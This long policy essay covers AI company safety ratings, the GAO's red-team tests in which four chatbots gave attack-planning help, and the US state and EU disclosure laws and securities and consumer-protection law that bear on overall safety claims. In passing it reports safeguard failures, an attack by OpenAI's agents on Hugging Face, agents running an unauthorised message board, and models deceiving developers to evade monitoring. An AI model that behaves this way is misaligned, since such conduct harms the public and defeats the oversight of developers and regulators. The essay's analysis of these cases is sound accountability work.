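Different raters rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that AI Lab Watch also considered evidence such as safety research and model cards, while their own scoring gave Meta credit for describing threats and monitoring in more detail in its policy. Both rankings can be accurate for what they measure, but neither shows which company's products are safer.

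A company's result depends as much on the grading scale as on the evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain but left the grading to its own reviewers, who gave Anthropic a B-. SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic would be an F in an American school. The two assessments cover different versions of Anthropic's policy, but much of the gap probably comes from the raters' different standards.

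### Four chatbots, one finding

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested products directly. In the spring of 2026, its investigators secretly tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, reports that the investigators obtained usable information from all four in less than 12 hours of testing each. GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable". It released its report on 18 November.

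The investigators tested each of the four platforms once. They randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to a scenario involving economic damage. GAO named the platforms but did not say which produced which result. It also withheld the prompts and techniques, because publishing them could help others repeat the tests.

All four platforms gave the investigators usable information, but the finding doesn't show which platform resisted longest or gave away most. Some safeguards did work, but readers don't know which companies they belonged to. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, although GAO could not determine whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

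GAO and Anthropic agreed that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between platforms. Even if GAO had named the platform behind each result, a ranking would have been unfair because the scenarios differed. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured how far people could get without AI. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

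These limits would weaken a ranking of the platforms more than they weaken the finding about each one. One success shows that a platform's safeguards could fail in that way at that time, but estimating how often they fail takes many more trials. Even if all four platforms were equally easy to misuse, four successes in four tests would be statistically compatible with a true success rate slightly under one half.

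OpenAI's response shows that a company can have a high average and still have a serious failure. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified three ChatGPT responses that fell short of its policies. IBTimes UK reports that the company had reviewed 325 responses. If the three were among them, more than 99% of those responses met OpenAI's own standard. Kevin Walsh of GAO said of the platforms' safeguards, "We got the nefarious information that we were after," and GAO concluded that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could help with an attack.

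OpenAI also reran the requests on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. It said Astra refused the prompts behind the three faulty responses and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO did not verify this result. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring, which is plausible, but tests from the spring cannot confirm it.

According to FedScoop, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that it does not moderate all accounts the same way and considers the paid American accounts that GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones. GAO's result may therefore not apply to every kind of Grok account. But a misuser can also pay for a subscription, so if paid accounts have looser moderation, they may be the least protected version of Grok available to that person.

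Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, cited its findings to argue for legislation and promised early hearings on AI risks. The finding that safeguards failed on four widely used platforms may be enough for that purpose, but it doesn't help a school or company choose among them.

### The case for grades, and two useful additions

Few people have time to study nine companies, let alone every product each one sells. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores, but most readers will look only at the table. A legislator who sees that no company got more than a C+ learns something useful in a few seconds. The Future of Life Institute uses the same 37 indicators for each company, so readers can compare firms that describe their safety in very different terms.

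Grades may also put pressure on companies. Tegmark told Axios that the Index was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, after little or no interest at first. But he is not a neutral source, and xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition. The Index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause development. Any pressure from earlier editions did not prevent that, though nobody knows whether the companies would have weakened them further without it.

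According to Stelling and colleagues, scores can also help by showing which commitments companies have already made, because others then find it harder to claim that such commitments are impractical. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A detailed score can give staff who want stronger safeguards a list of precedents to show their managers.

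Axios cautions that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that its reviewers include several researchers and advocates who share its concerns. These concerns could make their grades harsher than another panel's, but are less likely to explain why some companies did better than others, since the same reviewers graded every company in a given domain.

Raters could keep these benefits and add two figures for readers who need to know about particular products. They could print a score for the company's weakest product next to the overall grade, and report how many products and how much traffic the company's main safeguards cover. The imaginary company might then report, "We block 98.2% of dangerous requests, weighted by traffic, but only 20% on our weakest surface. Our strongest filter runs on two of our three surfaces, which carry 99% of traffic."

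A rater could also limit how far good results make up for bad ones. A British driving examiner fails a candidate for a single dangerous fault, however well the rest of the test has gone. Similarly, a rater could cap a company's grade at C while one of its widely available products lacks a safeguard that the company's own case for safety depends on. Setting this threshold would require judgment, as does choosing the weights in an average.

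The Future of Life Institute could start by asking companies to name the surfaces on which their main safeguards do not run. It already sends them 35 questions, including three about internal use. It could not verify the answers, and scoring companies on their weakest product might penalize honest ones, since a rival that did not disclose a neglected app would score better. To reduce this unfairness, raters could use the same list of surfaces for every company, including contractor platforms and internal use, and print "no evidence" wherever a company has not answered.

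## Which laws require disclosure, and which products can fall outside them?

Companies can ignore a rater's survey, as xAI and Mistral did with the latest AI Safety Index, but they have less choice about disclosures required by law. California already makes large AI developers publish safety documents. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, though some Illinois duties start a year later, and the European Union (EU) has its own rules. All four regimes require a report when a company releases a powerful new model, but none clearly requires one when an existing model appears on a new platform or loses a safeguard on a platform where it was already available.

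### Which companies and risks California covers

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more about their systems and outsiders can check what they publish. The legislature followed with SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed an early draft and called the bill "light-touch", because companies would have to explain their safety plans but the state would not set standards for them.

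California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

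The law concerns only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Grok's sexualised images of real people therefore fall outside the law, whichever product generates them.

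### What California makes public

SB 53 requires large developers to produce four kinds of document.

| Document | What it covers | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's approach to all its frontier models | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | One model | Before or at the release of a new or "substantially modified" model | The public |
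| Summary of risk from internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | State officials |
| Incident report | One "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

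The transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card. But the law doesn't require developers to list surfaces or state which safeguards run on each one. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

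A company's duty to publish a transparency report depends partly on what counts as deploying a model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but excludes access given mainly for "developing or evaluating" it. Anthropic's contractors were grading and testing its models, so the platforms they used probably fall under this exclusion. It is also unclear whether those platforms count as internal use, because the contractors worked for outside vendors. A platform with 50,000 users could therefore be left out of both the public report on deployment and the confidential summary of internal use. A company can still cover such platforms in its framework, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing a model.

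The company also has considerable say over when a modified model needs a new report. Its framework must describe how it decides whether a modification is "substantial", but the law provides no test. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards. SB 53 does not specify whether removing a model's safeguards makes it a modified version.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, but only if the deception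 materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether the agents' unauthorised message board met those conditions. Anthropic's classifier gap almost certainly does not qualify, because Anthropic found no resulting harm and a person had set the flag.

Californians cannot use a public records request to see incident reports or summaries of internal use. From 2027, the state's emergency agency will publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, so readers may not be able to tell which company or product was involved.

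### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rewrite brought the act close to California's law. It also introduced the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

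The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word as California's law does, and it has the same triggers for a transparency report. It requires more in a framework, which must describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

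Large developers must also register with this office every two years and update their registration when ownership or other registered information changes. The registration identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its products. The office can add reporting duties by regulation, including duties to publish information after an incident, so it could close some of the gaps without a new law.

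Illinois goes further by requiring audits. SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, including the rule that it follow its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

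The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from tying the auditor's fee to the result. The company must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess how well the company has organised compliance, including by its contractors. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

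An auditor who asked about contractors might have found Anthropic's missing platforms. But the audit tests compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

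It is unclear when the Illinois duty on transparency reports starts. The Act takes effect in 2027, and its framework and audit rules begin in 2028, but the clause on transparency reports gives no date. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) reads that duty as starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and the audit as starting that year. The difference will matter little, because California already requires nearly the same report. Illinois adds a requirement that large developers provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form.

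### The European Union

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a company has met its legal duties. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

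Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a company writes a framework for its models and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. It must fully assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market, and report its measures to the Office. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says a significant update to an existing model also calls for this process. Between full assessments, the company must keep monitoring the model and run lighter tests at trigger points it chooses in advance.

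The public sees less than the AI Office does. The Code calls for companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risks, and it exempts models that meet its criteria for being "similarly safe or safer". A company can also skip independent outside testing if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the safety comparison between models rests partly on benchmark results. Capability tests don't reveal differences in safeguards, so the comparison has to cover safeguards too.

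Companies must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that they must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code also requires a company to reassess its framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

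### Five events, and who would hear about them

Under the state laws, a new app built on an existing model doesn't require a transparency report, because the model is neither new nor modified. A company's own framework could set a stricter rule. The Code also applies to models and not to the systems built around them, but companies should take foreseeable software into account under the Code because it can affect how well safeguards work. Changes in who can use a model or what tools it has may also be trigger points for lighter tests. A new app could therefore lead to more tests, but whether the AI Office would receive a new report depends on the case.

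**An exemption for a large customer.** The state laws require a transparency report to list "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use. An exemption for one customer can leave the general restriction in place, so the company may not have to mention it. If the company has promised in its framework that every customer will face the safeguard, it has to change the framework or violate it. Companies are even less likely to disclose exemptions for the American government, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it excludes risks from the government's lawful activity. It is unclear whether the Code requires disclosure, which probably depends on how much the exemption weakens the safeguards.

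A company can't report a lapsed safeguard it doesn't know about, but a law can require it to look for lapses or report those it finds. All three states require a company to follow its own framework, so a lapse may break the law. However, the company has to report a lapse it discovers only if it amounts to a critical safety incident. In Illinois, an auditor may uncover the lapse later. Under the Code, a company must reassess its framework once it has reason to believe that a safeguard has become materially less effective or that the company has seriously departed from the framework. The assessment must record the departure and the reasons for it, but it is unclear whether the company would have to report every such lapse to the AI Office.

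Suppose a company temporarily blocks a model's internet access and later restores it. If the block was part of its framework, the state laws may require the company to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. If the company announced the block only in a blog post, it probably has no such duty. This gives companies a reason to keep temporary measures out of their frameworks. The Code requires a reassessment if ending the measure is likely to change systemic risk materially, but the reassessment doesn't necessarily lead to a public notice.

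Under the state laws, publishing a model's weights counts as deployment because it lets others copy and modify the model. But a developer does not owe a transparency report for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if it also makes larger ones. By a common rule of thumb, basic training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A 30-billion-parameter model such as Meta's Muse Glimmer would therefore need about 560 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold and about 56 trillion to reach the European one. Muse Glimmer is very probably below the American threshold and may also be below the European one. However, Meta trained it with the help of the larger Muse Spark, and the state laws do not specify whether computing used for one model counts towards another that learns from it.

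The table gives the likely result for each event. The results are the same for California and New York, at least until New York's new office adds duties.

| Event | California and New York: must the company report it? | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| New app for an old model | No, unless the company's framework treats it as a substantial modification | As in California | Unclear: more tests may follow, and a report depends on the case |
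| Exemption for a large customer | No, unless it requires a material change to the framework | As in California, but from 2028 an auditor must describe any material breach of the framework | Unclear: it depends on how far the exemption weakens the safeguards |
| Safeguard that lapses unnoticed | No, unless it leads to a critical safety incident | As in California, but an auditor may find it later | Not while it is unnoticed; after discovery, a serious lapse requires a reassessment, but a report is unclear |
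| Stopgap that ends | Only if this materially changes the framework | As in California, from 2028 | Unclear: a reassessment may be necessary |
| Open-weight release below 10²⁶ operations | No | No | It depends on the model, because the EU threshold is lower |

Whether these laws require disclosure depends little on how many people use the affected product. Under state law, a company could remove a safeguard from an app with ten million users without having to report it, but still have to publish a report for a slightly improved model with a few hundred customers.

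An employee may still alert the authorities. The California and Illinois laws protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, so a contractor who noticed that a model answered questions it should have refused would probably not be covered. New York's rewritten law has no whistleblower protection of its own.

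### Anthropic's two frameworks

A company may have a voluntary safety policy alongside one required by law. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, before any of these laws. In December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

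The two documents cover different risks. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The thresholds in the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development. The compliance framework is therefore the better starting point for Anthropic's policy on cyberattacks, while the voluntary policy is more useful on the possibility that AI speeds up AI research dangerously.

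Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its voluntary policy. In one of them, it disclosed the gap on its contractor platforms, although none of the state laws clearly required it to tell the public.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance document lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. If every promise were legally binding, companies might promise less. Developers can also revise a voluntary policy quickly as they learn, while the compliance document stays close to what regulators ask for.

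A claim such as "we follow our safety framework" is ambiguous when a company has two. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, which might describe Anthropic's voluntary policy as well as its compliance framework. The law doesn't specify whether a company that publishes two such documents must comply with both. If only the compliance framework counts, Anthropic could weaken its voluntary policy without being legally required to explain why. In either case, SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may apply to the company's voluntary reports.

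### Is the model the right thing to report on?

Reporting by model gives companies and officials a clear test. A model has a release date and a total for the computing used to train it, and outsiders can see whether its developer published a system card. Apps are harder to count because a developer may change its own every week and its customers may build thousands more through the API. If every interface change or business contract required a report, companies would have a lot of paperwork and officials might miss the few changes that mattered.

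Model reports also suit tests of what a model can do, because its weights have the same basic abilities wherever they run. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary". California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so it asks less of frontier developers with revenues below the $500 million threshold. It also recognised that smaller or older models may become dangerous, and told the state's technology department to review the definitions every year.

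This approach is weak because many safeguards are built into the surface and not the model, as Anthropic's contractor platforms showed. The state laws partly account for this by requiring a company to follow a framework that covers all its frontier models. If the company promises in its framework to run classifiers on every surface, it commits a breach by leaving them off one. But a vague framework is harder to breach, so a company that specifies where its safeguards run takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" protection.

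The burden on companies is a strong argument against requiring a full report for every app, but a much weaker one against requiring a short notice when a widely used product lacks a safeguard that the company's own risk assessment depends on. The company needs to know about such gaps anyway to assess its risk. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible threshold, which legislators could use to exempt small products from this requirement.

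### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reported in July that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Congress, or a federal agency using powers Congress had given it, would have to act to override a state law; the administration's opposition is not enough.

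In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A company that takes part can still owe reports to the states. In mid-July, Latham & Watkins wrote that the administration might later adopt binding federal rules on audits and incident reporting.

California and New York can also accept a federal incident reporting system in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. Illinois requires the federal system to include comparable audits as well. Companies would then file fewer overlapping reports, but they would still publish the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require.

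Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws together a de facto national standard, because developers release their models nationwide. If a federal law simply cancelled these laws, companies could still publish system cards and risk reports, as several did before SB 53, but states could no longer use the laws to fine them for stopping. The EU's rules would still apply to models on the European market, though much of what companies report under them goes only to officials.

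## When is an overall safety claim unlawful?

Anthropic had no clear legal duty to tell the public that its classifiers were off on its contractor platforms. But it had chosen to publish a risk rating for all its activities, and a company that makes public claims takes on duties it could otherwise avoid. In the United States, an overall safety claim may violate California's SB 53, consumer protection law or securities law. These laws protect different people, so a claim that complies with one can still violate another.

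### California's ban on misleading statements

Besides requiring reports, SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have implemented their safety framework or complied with it, as WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains. Neither ban is limited to the documents the law requires, so both could apply to a blog post, an interview or a voluntary risk report.

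The clause exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a claim but never checked it would have acted in good faith, though perhaps not reasonably. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added this exemption by amendment. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to California Compute's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025). Only the state's attorney general can sue. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. For such a company, a public finding that it had misled people would probably do more harm than the fine.

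Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would be a good test of the clause, although no official is known to have brought a case over it. SB 53 was already in force, the rating concerned catastrophic risk, and Anthropic later judged it one step too low. Nothing suggests bad faith, so a case would depend on whether the original rating was reasonable. Anthropic could defend the rating by citing its regular inventories and the test prompts it sent to three cloud services. The state could reply that Anthropic's own staff had set the flag and hired the vendors. Anthropic's position is weaker for the months after April, when it knew about the gap and left the old rating uncorrected. But the clause bans making a misleading statement, and a court might decide that leaving one in place doesn't count as making it.

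A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because SB 53 also requires them to publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The objection is stronger for interviews and voluntary reports. Anthropic disclosed its contractor gap in a voluntary report, and a more cautious legal department might have advised against the disclosure.

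A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could hardly mislead anyone about whether it had complied with them.

### What the FTC counts as deception

The *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) gives the test used by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC generally presumes that safety claims are material. It judges an advertisement by its net impression, not sentence by sentence. Accurate small print may not correct a false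 headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A claim can be deceptive even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone.

A developer that advertises its models as protected but lists the exceptions deep in a long risk report would have a weak defence against claims from consumers who saw only the advertisement.

The test is less useful to people who are at risk but aren't customers. Someone who bought a Grok subscription because of the January post about the paywall might have been deceived in the FTC's sense, since free users could still edit images elsewhere. A woman whose photograph somebody altered on the free app suffered far more harm, but she hadn't bought anything because of the post.

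In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered a manufacturer's silence about a rare danger. Hot fuel could spurt from a tractor's tank when the driver opened the cap, and the company knew this but did not warn its customers effectively. The commissioners decided that its silence was not deceptive, partly because accidents were so rare that the tractors were still reasonably fit for use. But they found it unfair, because the injuries were severe and a proper warning would have cost little. An AI developer might likewise be right that its products are safe on the whole and still have to warn about a dangerous exception.

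A complaint against Zoom, the video-call company, involved something closer to a claim about safeguards. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for its meetings when only those hosted on customers' own servers, through a product called Connecter, had it. Zoom settled without a court ruling on the allegation. It paid no fine but had to set up a security programme and accept outside assessments of it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Consumers can't sue under the FTC's statute, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

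### Praise too vague to sue over

Courts call a statement "puffery", rather than a factual claim, when it is so vague or so plainly promotional that no reasonable person would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer, alleging that it had described its compliance procedures in reassuring terms while breaking Medicare rules. A federal appeals court in New York ruled that the insurer's statements about having policies and procedures in place were too generic to mislead investors.

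Anthropic's founders called the company "a deeply values-driven organization" in a letter to prospective shareholders, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A court would almost certainly regard this as puffery. The phrase "strongest safeguards", in the headline of City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, is harder to classify. It may be ordinary boasting, but Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a boast is easier to check when a company ties it to particular facts. If Anthropic meant that its safeguards were stronger than its rivals', the FTC could ask what evidence the company had before it made the claim.

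The puffery rule gives companies another reason to prefer vague claims to specific ones, even though specific claims are much more useful to readers.

### Silence and half-truths in securities law

Rule 10b-5(b), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), bans false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares and other securities. It also bans omitting a material fact needed to keep the company's other statements from misleading people. The Supreme Court limited the ban on omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024).

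Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a strict limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that would start in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was shrinking, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

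The justices ruled unanimously that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule requires disclosure. Investors have to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents would be a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert would be a half-truth.

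A developer that published nothing about its classifiers would not violate Rule 10b-5(b) merely by failing to disclose a gap in their coverage. But if it published a list of people who could use its models without classifiers and left out 50,000 contractors, an investor could argue that the list was a half-truth. The investor would also have to prove that the omission was material to a reasonable investor, that the company knew of it or was reckless, and that it caused a loss. Anthropic's omission in February seems to have been an honest mistake, so a claim over it would probably fail because the investor could not prove knowledge or recklessness.

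A company that sells shares to the public has stricter duties. It files a registration statement with the SEC, including a prospectus for investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out something that the law required or that was needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the problem. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't. Federal law protects some forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering (IPO).

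An opinion in a registration statement can mislead too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer. The company may sincerely believe this, but investors will assume the belief has some sensible basis. "We rate the risk as low" is also an opinion, and an investor could reasonably assume the assessors had checked the main places where the models run.

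| Rule | Whom it protects | Can silence alone break it? | Does an honest mistake excuse the company? | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's ban on misleading statements | The public | No | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | California's attorney general |
| FTC deception test | Consumers | Usually not, though silence may be unfair | No | The FTC |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | People who buy or sell securities | No | Yes, unless the company was reckless | The SEC and investors |
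| Section 11 | Buyers of shares sold under the registration statement | Yes, if the law required the missing fact | No | Those buyers |

### BP and a rig it did not own

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and began one of the largest oil spills in history. The well was BP's, but a contractor, Transocean, owned the rig and employed most of the crew.

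In the years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP had told investors about its operating management system, a common set of safety requirements and procedures. It was introducing the system across its operations after several serious accidents, including a 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery. BP named the Gulf of Mexico among the places that had begun using the system. Investors later alleged that it did not apply to rigs owned by contractors. The Deepwater Horizon's crew worked under Transocean's safety system, which a "bridging document" connected to BP's. If the investors were right, BP's description was misleading about the rig that exploded, although it was accurate for sites BP owned.

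Judge Keith Ellison, of the federal court in Houston, dismissed many of the investors' claims in 2012 and 2013 but let some claims about BP's safety statements proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a case, so his rulings did not establish that BP had committed fraud. They do suggest that a court may look closely at the scope of a safety system that a company describes to investors.

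The investors then tried to sue as a group. Ellison refused to allow this for claims about BP's statements before the spill, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in *Ludlow v. BP* (2015). The investors had calculated their losses as if none of them would have bought the shares had they known the true risk, but some might have bought them anyway. The court allowed a group case over BP's later statements about how fast oil was leaking, which BP settled for $175 million. The group case ended without a finding on whether BP's claims about its management system were fraudulent.

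### Vale and its dam certificates

Vale, a Brazilian mining company whose shares also trade in New York, made a claim that was easier to check. It told investors that auditors had certified all its dams as stable and that it followed the strictest international practices. In January 2019, one of its dams holding back mining waste collapsed near the town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people.

The SEC sued Vale in April 2022. It alleged that from 2016 the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates, and had known for years that the Brumadinho dam did not meet international safety standards. The SEC also alleged that Vale had misled investors in its sustainability reports as well as in its formal filings.

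Vale agreed in March 2023 to pay $55.9 million, consisting of a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the SEC's account was right. Vale's claim had a clear denominator, all of its dams, but a figure of 100% gives little assurance if the certificates behind it are unreliable. A developer that reports classifiers on every surface should likewise be able to show that they work on each one.

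### How far the comparison with AI goes

The BP case closely resembles Anthropic's contractor gap. Both companies described a safety system in broad terms, and each system reportedly did not cover a place where contractors worked. But the Deepwater Horizon had another safety system, run by an experienced drilling company. Anthropic's contractor platforms had refusal training and vendors' background checks, which Anthropic judged inadequate to stop a determined attacker. In that respect, Anthropic's omission was more serious than the one alleged against BP.

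An investor would still find it harder to sue over the AI case. BP and Vale lost billions in market value after fatal disasters. Anthropic found no harm from its gap, and its shares were not publicly traded when it disclosed it. A judge can also compare a dam with long-established engineering standards, but developers and researchers still disagree about what a safe model is and how to test for one. A claim such as "our classifiers run on all traffic" avoids most of this difficulty because engineers can check it against the company's records.

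Importance under securities law also depends on what matters to investors. A gap in bioweapon safeguards may matter a great deal to the public but hardly affect a company's expected profits, which would give the company a defence. Developers may weaken this defence if they warn investors about safety risks when they list their shares. Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand, business and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

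### Accusations against OpenAI and an inquiry into the industry

No court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier developer's overall safety claim was unlawfully misleading. OpenAI has faced the most prominent accusations.

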